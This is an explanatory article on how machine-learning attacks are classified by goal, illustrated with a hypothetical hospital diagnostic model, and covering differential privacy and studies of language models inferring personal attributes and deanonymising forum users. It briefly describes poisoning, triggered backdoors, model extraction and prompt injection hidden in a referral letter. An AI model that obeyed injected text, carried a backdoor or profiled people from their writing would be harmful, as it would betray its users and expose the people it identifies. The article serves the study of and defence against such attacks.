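# Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability and Privacy as Attack Goals in Machine Learning

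## What do confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy mean for a machine-learning system?

Machine-learning security is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Analysts commonly sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Three categories come from ordinary computer security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers) and availability (the system works when its users need it). In their survey *SoK* (2018, revised from a 2016 version), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues added privacy and noted that the four categories seemed to form two pairs. These terms need some care because security specialists first applied them to stored information, and a model is not much like a stored file.

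### From patient records to a decision

In an invented but ordinary example, a hospital supplies a software vendor with years of chest scans, each with the diagnosis its doctors eventually reached. The vendor trains a diagnostic model on these records and hosts it on its own servers. The hospital's clinicians send in new scans and get back an estimated probability of disease. Outside clinics make some of these scans, and referring offices write the notes that accompany them, so people who work for neither the hospital nor the vendor can influence some of the inputs.

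Papernot and colleagues distinguish the same four kinds of party: data owners (here the hospital), providers (the vendor), consumers (the clinicians) and outsiders. Patients are not a separate class in this scheme, which matters for privacy because the records are about them.

The diagnostic model is a mathematical function, h(x, θ). The input x is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in the scan and the patient's age. The parameters θ are also numbers, often a great many of them, and they determine what the function does with x. In training, the vendor takes n past cases, each an input xᵢ with its recorded diagnosis yᵢ, and searches for the parameters that fit them best:

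θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [ loss(h(x₁, θ), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ, θ), yₙ) ]

The loss is a number that is small when the prediction agrees with the recorded diagnosis and large when it does not. It does not measure whether the recorded diagnosis is correct, so if somebody changes the records, the best-fitting θ changes too.

After training, the vendor measures how well the model does on cases it kept out of the training set. The model then goes into everyday use, called inference, in which θ stays fixed and the server computes h(x, θ) for each new scan. Some systems instead keep updating θ as new cases arrive, which is called online learning. An outsider who can send inputs to such a system can also influence its training.

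The model is one step between a patient and a decision. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the steps with a car. A camera photographs a traffic sign, software turns the image file into an array of numbers between 0 and 1, the model computes a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes. In the hospital, a scanner produces an image file of the patient's chest, software turns the file into an array of features, and the model computes a probability of, say, 0.83. A rule in the vendor's software flags every scan above 0.5, and a radiologist reads the flagged scans first. The deployed system includes all of these steps, along with the filters, data stores, hardware and users. An attacker can interfere at any point, whether in the physical scene, the file, the model or the output on its way to the radiologist.

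Good test results offer little protection against an attacker. Papernot and colleagues explained in 2016 that the usual procedure assumes training cases, test cases and the cases met in real use all come from the same probability distribution, and test accuracy is an average over that distribution. A model can therefore score very well and still be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur by chance but that an attacker can create deliberately. One model with nearly state-of-the-art accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images that Ian Goodfellow and co-workers had altered to mislead it.

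### Two kinds of error

Suppose the vendor tests its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The counts are made up.

| | Model flags disease | Model does not flag disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Patient does not have it | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

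The software wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy patients, a false-positive rate of 5%, and misses 10 of the 100 sick patients, a false-negative rate of 10%. The vendor can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. If the software flags scans above 0.3 instead of 0.5, it will usually miss fewer sick patients but flag more healthy ones.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is 94.5%, but a program that cleared everybody without looking at any scans would reach 90%. If an attacker caused the model to miss one more sick patient, accuracy would fall only to 94.4%, a change that would probably go unnoticed.

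The error an attacker wants depends on the system. In a face-recognition login, a false positive lets the wrong person in. An intruder trying to evade a detector of network break-ins wants a false negative instead.

### The classical triad

The three older categories go back to the days of shared mainframes. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, credited them to security specialists such as Anderson and described each as a kind of violation:

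- Unauthorized release: somebody without permission reads stored information and takes advantage of it. Saltzer and Schroeder also put the unauthorized use of a proprietary program here, and sometimes traffic analysis, in which an intruder observes only the patterns of use and infers some of the content from them.
- Unauthorized modification: somebody without permission changes stored information, possibly without ever seeing what he has changed.
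- Unauthorized denial of use: an intruder keeps an authorized user from reaching or changing information. Their examples run from crashing the system to firing a bullet into the computer.

These violations destroy confidentiality, integrity and availability. Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, and warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the machine. They defined privacy separately, as a person's or organization's socially defined ability to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released, but then set it aside to write about mechanisms.

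Congress enacted the current US statutory definitions of integrity, confidentiality and availability in a 2014 law on federal agencies' information security. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (in title 44), integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. It includes authenticity and nonrepudiation (assurance that a party cannot later deny having sent or approved something). Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, including protections for personal privacy and proprietary information. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

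Both sets of definitions are about stored information that people read, change or block. They are awkward to apply to machine learning. If an outside clinic alters one of its own scans before sending it in, the diagnosis can be wrong even though no record at the hospital and no parameter at the vendor has changed. And even if a clinician asks only permitted questions and nobody opens a forbidden file, the answers can carry traces of θ and the training records, because each answer depends on θ, which depends on those records.

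Papernot and colleagues classify attacks by their effect on what comes out of the system. They define an attack on integrity as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. An attack on availability prevents legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or reaching the system's features, so a server that replies immediately with nonsense can count as unavailable. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or the data behind it.

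### Threat models

An asset is something worth protecting. In the hospital example, the assets include the patient records, the parameters that the vendor paid to obtain, the correctness of the diagnoses, and the service itself. An attacker's goal is what they want to do to an asset, and their capabilities are what they can observe or change to achieve it. A threat model is a statement of the goals and capabilities that the designers intend to defend against.

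Without a threat model, a claim of security is nearly impossible to check. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use a negative requirement, because showing that a system meets it means showing that you have anticipated every possible threat. The claim "This model is secure" has the same problem. A tester can at least try to refute a more specific claim, such as "An outsider with 10,000 queries and no knowledge of the parameters cannot copy this model to within 5% of its accuracy."

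*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code of the learning algorithm. He may also have query access, meaning he can submit inputs and receive outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can tamper with training examples but not with their labels (here, the diagnoses).

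The hospital's parties differ in which of these capabilities they have. Clinicians have query access. An engineer at the vendor may control the parameters and the code. An outside clinic controls only some inputs at the time of use, but if the vendor adds this year's scans to next year's training set, the clinic also controls a little of the training data.

What an attacker can do also depends on how much he knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface reveals, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Papernot and colleagues note that companies compress models and ship them on smartphones, where reverse engineering may recover the parameters, so a vendor cannot count on an attacker remaining limited to black-box knowledge.

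The threat model is based on a trust model, a description of which parties are trustworthy and for what. Trust can be partial, so the hospital might trust the vendor to store its records safely but not to refrain from using them in another product.

### The four goals in the hospital

Confidentiality means keeping the model, its parameters and its data from people not entitled to them. For example, a rival company would violate it by borrowing a clinician's account, sending the model many thousands of scans and training its own model on the answers until the copy agrees with the original on almost every input.

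The system has integrity as long as no attacker influences its outputs or behaviour. For example, an outside clinic that earns money from follow-up treatment could slightly alter the scans of healthy patients. This would raise the probabilities above 0.5 and produce false positives that the clinic could bill for.

Availability means that legitimate users can get meaningful outputs when they need them. An outsider could attack it by flooding the vendor's server with scans built to take far longer than usual to process. The answers would still be correct, but the emergency department would get them forty minutes late.

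Privacy means that the use of data should not expose or harm the people it describes, even through permitted queries. Suppose a clinician with a valid account submits an old scan of an acquaintance, which the system permits. The output is much more confident than for comparable scans, so he infers that the scan was in the training set. If the vendor trained the model only on patients from a tuberculosis ward, he has learned something about his acquaintance's medical history.

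US regulators already treat several of these risks as routine concerns for medical software. In January 2025 draft guidance on devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed data poisoning, model stealing, evasion and leakage of training data among the risks that cyber threats could create, and gave wrong diagnoses and privacy breaches as possible results. None of the seven risks listed is an attack on speed or access, although the draft names availability as a security objective for such devices. This omission matters little because the list is explicitly a set of examples.

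### Names of the common attacks

Most names for attacks describe a method without specifying the goal. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, describe poisoning attacks on both availability and integrity. Eight names recur in the literature.

- Evasion is altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model errs. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.
- Poisoning is altering the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves.
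- A backdoor is misbehaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be as simple as a small white square in an image.
- Model extraction is copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it, as the rival company does to the vendor.
- Membership inference is determining whether a given record was in the training data.
- Training-data extraction goes further and recovers training records themselves, from a model's outputs or its parameters.
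- A resource attack is an input or a training change that makes the model use excessive time, energy or money. Vassilev and colleagues call it an energy-latency attack.
- Prompt injection is text that a language model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. If the vendor added a language model to summarise referral letters, a sentence hidden in one of the letters could serve.

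## Where does the four-goal model come from, and what does its "duality" claim say?

The four goals come from two literatures. Computer security had long used confidentiality, integrity and availability. Researchers who studied attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors made their own list, which at first included only integrity and availability and defined both by the mistakes a classifier makes.

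### Integrity and availability as kinds of error

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their example an intrusion detection system, a program that labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion. They described an attack on such a system by three properties:

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the system learns by tampering with its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the finished system.
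- Specificity: a targeted attack is about one input or a handful of them, and an indiscriminate attacker is happy with any error of the right sort.
- Security violation: in an integrity attack the system labels intrusions as normal (false negatives), and in an availability attack it makes so many errors, false negatives and false positives alike, that it becomes "effectively unusable".

Barreno and colleagues called availability the broader of the two classes. For example, an attacker might cause the detector to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator has to switch it off.

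The list of violations doesn't include theft of information. Barreno and colleagues knew that attackers probe a system to learn its internal state, and they suggested hiding information as a defence. But in their scheme an attacker wants this information in order to get an intrusion past the detector, so learning it belongs under influence, as a method of attack.

Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) changed the definitions by tying each violation to a goal of the defender. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and attackers defeat it through false negatives. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, and attackers defeat it by causing denial of service, "usually via false positives". Two options for each of the three properties give at least eight classes of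 attack, which the paper illustrates with invented attacks on a spam filter.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The attacker sends harmless messages that resemble a coming spam campaign, so the filter learns to let the campaign through | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so the retrained filter blocks normal email |
| Exploratory | The attacker rewords the spam until the filter lets it through | The attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

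Each cell has a targeted version (one particular spam message, one particular inbox) and an indiscriminate one, which makes eight.

The buried inbox does not fit the definition very well, because the bounces and replies really are not spam and the filter makes no mistake. Barreno and colleagues also imagined somebody sending a filter so many images that its slow image processing delays everyone's mail, which again needs no false positive. The word "usually" allows for both cases, but it also means false positives were never a full account of availability, even for spam filters.

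The 2010 paper also put the taxonomy into mathematical form, as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker chooses a procedure for altering the data that the classifier will meet in use and, in a causative attack, another for altering the training data. The algorithm then produces a classifier f, and the players add up the damage over an evaluation set E:

total cost to the defender = the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all (x, y) in E

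Here x is an input, y its true label and f(x) the label the classifier gives it. C is the cost of that combination, and Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The influence property determines which moves the attacker can make. Integrity and availability attacks differ only in C, which is high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack.

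Suppose a spam filter lets 10 spam messages through and blocks 45 legitimate ones. If the penalty is 20 for each missed spam message and 1 for each blocked legitimate message, the total is 10 × 20 + 45 × 1 = 245. If the penalties are swapped, the total is 10 × 1 + 45 × 20 = 910. An attacker who gets the filter to block 30 more legitimate messages raises the first total by 30 and the second by 600. The attack is therefore worth 20 times as much to an attacker who uses the second set of penalties as to one who uses the first.

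In this game, the attacker switches goals by changing only the costs. This already made much of the case for treating integrity and availability as related goals, six years before Papernot and colleagues wrote of a duality. But the game covers only attacks that work through classification errors, which excludes the delayed mail.

### Privacy joins the list

Three of the Berkeley researchers also co-wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), whose title the NIST taxonomy now shares. The paper returned to the 2006 wording for availability, in which errors of both kinds make the system unusable. A few lines later, however, it explained an availability violation as a denial of service in which the filter blocks benign input, which is the 2010 version. The group seems never to have quite settled on one definition.

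Huang and colleagues' main addition was a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker obtains information from the learner and so compromises "the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". They acknowledged that the original taxonomy had not captured this, and they discussed it apart from the other two because it was "qualitatively different". They do not explain the phrase, but the attacks they describe make the difference fairly plain. An attacker queries a released model to learn about the records it was trained on, and the model may answer every query correctly, so counting false positives and false negatives would not reveal the attack.

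In their account, privacy violations can be causative as well as exploratory. An attacker who controls some training examples may try to manipulate the system into revealing the others. Privacy therefore combines with the other two properties just as integrity and availability do, which raises the number of classes from eight to twelve.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), a group at the University of Cagliari, kept the three violations but defined them by access instead of by counting errors. Their paper, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, had appeared in a journal in 2014. An integrity violation lets the attacker reach the service or resource that the classifier protects. An availability violation denies legitimate users access to it. In a privacy violation, the attacker gets confidential information out of the classifier. Their example of a privacy violation is an attacker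 who reconstructs an enrolled user's biometric trait from the system's answers, with as few queries as possible.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) then redrew the line between integrity and availability. It defined an integrity attack as one that evades detection without compromising the system's normal operation, and an availability attack as one that compromises the normal functions legitimate users rely on. It also widened privacy to include private information about the system itself, as well as about its users and data. Its summary table lists model extraction in the column headed "Privacy / Confidentiality".

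That table lists no availability attack on a finished model and no privacy attack through training data, although Huang and colleagues had described the possibility of the second in 2011. It is a simplified list of the main attacks, so the two empty cells should not be taken to mean that such attacks are impossible.

The three-goal version is still used. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, sorts attacks by integrity, availability and privacy. It keeps almost the same definitions and puts private information about "the system itself, its users, or its data" all under privacy.

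How an attack is classified depends on which definition an analyst uses. The outside clinic's altered scans of healthy patients cause false positives in the hospital's model. In the 2010 scheme, false positives suggest an availability attack, although nobody has lost access to anything. Biggio and Roli would presumably call it an integrity attack, since the system still works normally for everyone else. It is certainly an integrity attack under the definition of Papernot and colleagues, because the attacker chooses the output. The older definitions assume a classifier that protects something by separating hostile input from benign input, which a diagnostic model does not do.

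### The four goals and the reasons for pairing them

The four goals of Papernot and colleagues are the union of the classical triad (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and the list of Huang and colleagues, which has privacy in place of a separate confidentiality goal.

Papernot and colleagues describe availability attacks as those in which the behaviour the attacker induces shuts out legitimate users. Taken literally, this description makes every availability attack a type of integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues had called availability the broader class in 2006, so the relation between the two more or less reversed in ten years.

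Papernot and colleagues do not define privacy as compactly as the other goals when they introduce it. They say that attacks which expose training data can affect the privacy of the data's source, and that it is hard to guarantee that taking part in a dataset does an individual no harm. They name three risks: membership inference, completing a record that the attacker partly knows, and training-data extraction. Later, when discussing defences, they offer one possible definition of a privacy-preserving model, as one that reveals no additional information about the subjects of its training data.

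The paper lists the four goals and then says that a duality emerges from this view: "attacks on system integrity and availability are closely related in goal and method", and so are attacks on confidentiality and privacy. It supports each half of the claim separately.

For integrity and availability, the reason is that both kinds of attack concern the model's outputs. An integrity attacker tries to control the outputs, while an availability attacker tries to reduce their quality (for example the model's confidence or consistency), the system's performance (for example its speed) or users' access to it. Papernot and colleagues add that most availability attacks poison the training data or lower the model's confidence, using many of the same methods as integrity attacks. They discuss lowered confidence under both goals. It is an attack on availability because it reduces the quality of the outputs,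 but it is also an integrity attack when the target is an intrusion detector that raises the alarm only if its confidence exceeds a threshold.

This half of the claim is better supported for methods than for goals. The sentence about duality describes a close relation in both, but the supporting passage says the goals "may be different" and relies mostly on the similar means. It also describes availability as somewhat different from integrity, because availability is about preventing access to an asset.

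Confidentiality and privacy are paired because both concern information about the model and its data. For either goal, attacks expose this information and defences prevent the exposure. By 2018 Papernot and colleagues were attributing the distinction between the two to the trust model, that is, to which party distrusts which.

### What changed between 2016 and 2018

The sentence about duality is nearly identical in the two versions of the paper. The text around it changed more.

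| | 2016 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| List of goals | Four goals, followed by "three types of risks": failures of integrity, availability and privacy | Four goals, with no sentence about three risks |
| What confidentiality and privacy attacks concern | The model, which the next sentence expands to the model or its training data | The model and data |
| What separates confidentiality from privacy | Valuable intellectual property in some settings, sensitive training data in others | Which parties trust each other |
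| Probing a model to learn its characteristics | A matter of privacy | An attack on confidentiality |
| A self-driving car that an attacker forces to stop | Traffic on the highway stops | The owner cannot use the car |

The three risks in the 2016 version match the three violations of Huang and colleagues word for word. Confidentiality appears in one paragraph but not the next, and privacy seems to have been meant to cover it. The rest of that version supports this reading, since it describes an attacker who targets privacy as wanting information about "either the training data or the learned model itself".

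The change from "the model" to "the model and data" is smaller than it looks, because the 2016 introduction already defined confidentiality with respect to the model or its training data. The 2018 version adds test data and, more importantly, the data of the model's users, who may want to keep it confidential from the model's owner or private from other users. In the hospital example, user data includes the new scans that clinicians send to the vendor every day, which were never part of the training set.

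The revision was also incomplete. In 2018 Papernot and colleagues still wrote that an attacker who obtains training data and builds a substitute model from it may "undermine privacy". The earlier version had given either the training data or the model as the attacker's target. The later version deletes the model but leaves the word "either" before the training data.

This history helps explain an oddity in the table of attacks at inference, which appears in both versions. The table has two main headings, Integrity and Privacy. Integrity covers attacks that cause any wrong prediction or a particular one, and Privacy covers membership inference, training-data extraction and model extraction. Yet the 2018 text treats parameter extraction as an attack on the model's confidentiality. The simplest explanation is that the table dates from a time when "privacy" meant both privacy and confidentiality,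 and that nobody relabelled it. The authors do mention one link between model extraction and privacy, which is that models partly memorise their training data, but the table's heading is weak evidence that they considered copying a model a privacy violation in itself.

The table has no column for confidentiality or availability. The surveys of attacks in both versions also have headings for integrity and privacy (with confidentiality added in 2018), but none for availability. The paper therefore mostly treats the four goals as two. This simplifies the discussion if the paired goals belong together, but if they don't, readers will miss what is distinctive about availability.

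### "Duality" as kinship

In mathematics, "duality" means something much stronger than similarity. In projective geometry, a version of plane geometry in which parallel lines meet at infinity, any two distinct points lie on exactly one line. Swapping "point" and "line" and adjusting the grammar gives another true statement, that any two distinct lines meet in exactly one point. The same swap turns every theorem of the projective plane into a theorem. A strict duality between two security goals would likewise let us turn any true statement about one goal into a true statement about the other by swapping terms, and vice versa.

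Papernot and colleagues do not propose any such swap, and their text rules out the obvious one, replacing "integrity" with "availability". Immediately after the claim about pairs, they say that integrity makes sense for a model on its own. With "availability" substituted, that sentence would contradict the next one, in which they call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation".

The other pair, confidentiality and privacy, fails in the same way. The 2018 version describes confidentiality attacks by a white-box attacker as trivial, because he already has the parameters. But he does not automatically have the training records, so the corresponding statement about privacy is false. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Ateniese and co-workers in which the attacker fully knows the model and tries to learn only whether its training data had a certain statistical property. To do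 this, he has to assemble several datasets, some with the property and some without, train a model on each, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart.

Papernot and colleagues use "duality" to mean that the four goals form two pairs of closely related goals. The 2010 definitions of Barreno and colleagues come closer to a strict duality, because exchanging the labels "hostile" and "benign" turns a false negative into a false positive. Papernot and colleagues define integrity and availability more broadly and do not appeal to this exchange.

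They never stated a theorem, so it would be unfair to fault them for not proving one. But a claim that two goals are related is hard to refute, because almost any two attacks on the same system have something in common. Testing the claim requires specifying how the two goals are supposed to be alike.

### Four comparisons

Two goals may share a target, methods or defences, and success at one may bring success at the other. A pair can be closely related in one of these ways and only weakly related in the others.

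Goals share a target if attackers who pursue them act on the same thing, such as the parameters, the training records or the output. Papernot and colleagues base their argument mostly on shared targets. They treat outputs as the common target of integrity and availability, and the model and data as the common target of confidentiality and privacy. Whether two goals share a target depends on how finely one describes it. The clinic that alters scans and the outsider who floods the server both interfere with the output of the hospital's model, but the clinic changes its value while the outsider delays it.

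Shared methods are easier to make precise. Biggio and Roli write an attack as an optimisation problem:

D* = the D′ in Φ(D) that maximises A(D′, K)

The attacker starts with some inputs or training examples D, and Φ(D) is the set of altered versions he can produce. K is what he knows about the system, and A is a score for how well the altered data serve his goal. Two goals share a method if he can replace one score A with another while keeping the same Φ and the same search procedure. Φ and the search procedure must stay the same because the formula is so general that, if an analyst could choose both freely, nearly every attack would fit it and every goal would share its methods with every other.

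A shared defence is a measure that makes both kinds of attack harder. Barreno and colleagues gave the clearest early statement of this idea in a 2006 paper that matched defences to attacks. Against causative attacks on either integrity or availability, they recommended regularization, a penalty on complicated models that leaves an attacker less to exploit. For targeted causative attacks, they also recommended randomizing the boundary between the classes. Against exploratory attacks on either goal, they recommended hiding information. The two columns of their table are therefore almost the same. But they called this part of their work speculative and left testing the techniques' effectiveness to future research, so the table shows what they expected rather than measured results. A proper test would apply one defence and measure both kinds of attack before and after. It would also have to check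 for side effects, since a defence can help with one goal and harm the other.

The last comparison is whether achieving one goal also achieves another. If an attacker overwhelms an intrusion detector and the administrator switches it off, the attacker has also violated integrity, because intrusions now pass unchecked. An attacker who copies a model may also obtain some of its memorised training data. Unlike a shared target or method, this relation can hold in only one direction. Someone who establishes that a patient's scan was in the training set has violated that patient's privacy but learned almost nothing about the model's parameters. One therefore has to check each pair of goals in both directions.

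## Why add privacy when confidentiality is already on the list?

There is a decent case for leaving privacy off the list, because the US statutory definition of confidentiality already includes protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. On that reading, the patients' diagnoses and the vendor's parameters are both secrets, and a system that keeps them from outsiders has met the confidentiality goal.

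Some surveys of machine learning take the same view. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks into the three classical categories and covers privacy in one sentence: "Privacy equates to maintaining confidentiality." A list of three is also easier to use, because with four goals an analyst who finds a leaked chest scan has to decide whether to record a breach of confidentiality, privacy, or both.

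Papernot and colleagues do not make that decision much easier, because they explain the distinction in two ways. They attribute it to the trust model, but they also write that most confidentiality attacks are meant to expose properties of the model, and most privacy attacks are meant to expose properties of the data. If the type of asset were the only difference, privacy would not need to be a separate goal, since nobody splits integrity into one goal for the parameters and another for the training records.

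Toreini and colleagues lose something by merging privacy with confidentiality. They observe that policy documents on AI use "privacy" to mean control over how others use one's data and the right to restrict its processing, and they assign this mostly to security. They discuss the right to challenge data collection under auditability, which is about whether third parties can check a model, and their list of attacks covers neither right.

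The arguments for a separate goal are about permitted queries, about inference, and about whose interests the goal protects. They are not equally strong.

### Permitted queries

Systems usually keep secrets through access control, which refuses anyone without permission. Papernot and colleagues treat the theft of records during training as a "traditional access control problem" and leave it out of their survey. The remaining risk is information that leaks through the trained model's answers. The clinician who looked for his acquaintance in the training set made only permitted queries, so access control worked correctly but did not prevent the acquaintance's exposure.

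*Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a white paper from the Future of Privacy Forum and the software company Immuta, makes this point more generally. Older security and privacy frameworks assumed that harm begins when somebody gets access to data. A model can cause harm without such access because it may carry traces of its training data long after training ends.

This argument shows only that one mechanism, access control, is not enough. The goal could still be confidentiality. The clinician was not entitled to find out who was in the training set, so on most definitions he breached confidentiality, even though he did it by inference and not by opening a file. Security specialists have long known about such breaches. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that traffic analysis, which doesn't involve reading any messages, sometimes counts as unauthorized release. Stalla-Bourdillon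 and colleagues also concede that many attacks still require access to the model's output, which is why they count restricting that access among the simplest and most effective defences.

Treating privacy as a separate goal changes what a defender has to measure, from who may query the model to how much its answers reveal. Huang and colleagues mention secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several organisations train a model together without showing one another their records. Even with this secrecy during training, the finished model can leak those records to anyone who queries it.

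### Differential privacy

The best-known measure of how much a release reveals is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and co-workers introduced in 2006. It limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of what the owner releases. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

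- D₁ and D₂ are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. For example, D₁ contains the acquaintance's scan, and D₂ has some other patient's scan in its place.
- M is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a release. Here it is training, and the release is the trained model. M must involve some randomness, and the probabilities are over that randomness, with the data held fixed.
- S could be, for example, all the models that give the acquaintance's scan a probability above 0.9.
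- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and e is the constant 2.718… At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the release reveals nothing about anybody, but it is also useless.
- δ (delta) is an allowance for failure. It needs to be very small. A vendor who picks one of 1,000 patients at random and publishes the whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

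Huang and colleagues give the version with δ = 0 and explain how to achieve it by adding noise. Suppose the vendor wants to publish the share of its 1,000 training patients who have tuberculosis. Replacing one patient changes the share by at most 0.001. Before publishing, the vendor adds to the true share a random number z from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b sets the typical size of the noise. If the true share moves by 0.001, the density at any published figure changes by a factor of at most e^(0.001/b). Choosing b = 0.001 makes this limit e¹, so ε = 1.

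The noise in this example is typically about a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters. With only 100 patients, it would be ten times larger. Adding noise to models is harder than adding it to averages, but Huang and colleagues describe a method that adds Laplace noise to the learned weights of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. Other researchers randomise the training objective instead.

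The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker looks at the release and guesses "member" or "not a member". Let S be the set of all releases that would make him guess "member". If the acquaintance's record was in the training set, the probability of that guess is Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S], which is the attack's true-positive rate. If the record was not there, the probability is Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

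true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. An attacker who wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 non-members can therefore correctly flag at most about 27 of every 1,000 members. The same factor limits how much the release can change his estimate of the probability that someone is a member. If he starts at 50%, it can rise to at most 73%.

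The derivation makes no assumption about how the attacker reaches his guess. He may have unlimited computing power and know every record except one. Huang and colleagues describe such an attacker, who simulates the procedure with every possible value of the missing record and checks which simulation best matches what he observes. If ε is small enough and he doesn't observe too many releases, he will probably fail.

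That condition matters because the privacy losses from separate releases add up. After two releases at ε = 1 each, the limit on the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 7.4%, and after three it is 20%. Above a total ε of about 4.6, the formula allows a rate of 100%. Several records from one person have the same effect, so a patient with three scans in the training set gets the 20% limit unless the vendor counts all three as a single record. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the values of ε and δ and the unit they apply to.

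### What differential privacy permits

Differential privacy limits how much a release can depend on any one person's record. It does not restrict what the release would reveal without that record. If the hospital's model learns that a particular kind of shadow on a lung indicates tuberculosis, it would almost certainly have learned this without any one patient's record. An employer who gets hold of a job applicant's chest scan can then run it through the model and discover that the applicant has tuberculosis. The guarantee does not cover the applicant because his data was never in the training set.

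Papernot and colleagues worried that taking part in a dataset might harm an individual, and differential privacy addresses that worry by limiting the extra risk from taking part. It deliberately does not limit the harm that can come from what people learn from the dataset, because medical research would be impossible under a rule against learning facts about a population and applying them to new people.

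Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues call these "collective harms". Their example is a model that detects anxiety and depression in young children from voice recordings. Once the model exists, any recording of any child could be used for diagnosis, and protecting the children whose voices trained the model does not protect the others.

### Inference from ordinary text

Language models can make similar guesses from everyday writing. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Team members read the profiles and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They rated their certainty and the difficulty of each inference. This took about 112 hours. The team then gave the comments to nine language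 models and asked for up to three guesses per attribute, best guess first.

GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the team's label 85.5% of the time. One of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. First-guess accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, which had only 40 labels. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% overall and the largest 66%. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. The clues can be slight, as in one illustration where a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" and GPT-4 infers that he lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

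The 85.5% figure measures GPT-4's agreement with human readers, because the Reddit users never confirmed any of the labels. Those readers could also see which forums the comments came from and could search the web for difficult cases. The test included only the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so about three-quarters of the possible labels were missing or too uncertain to test. GPT-4 recovered most of what a careful reader could, at a price that makes it practical to profile thousands of people, but the figure does not mean that it worked out 85% of the personal facts about a random Reddit user.

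Removing the obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted the places, ages, dates, organisations and other details it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. For the easiest labels, which the writer had more or less stated outright, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were just 13 of these labels, so the drop reflects a single answer, from 9 correct to 8.

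More recent work has automated the remaining steps. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that collect a user's activity on Reddit and Twitter, analyse it and build a profile. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to identify people by name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of each user and a web search tool. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile.

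Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy targets, because somebody who links to a LinkedIn page is making little effort to stay anonymous. They also tried the agent on 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews published by the AI company Anthropic. The agent seems to have identified nine of them, although the team judged the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

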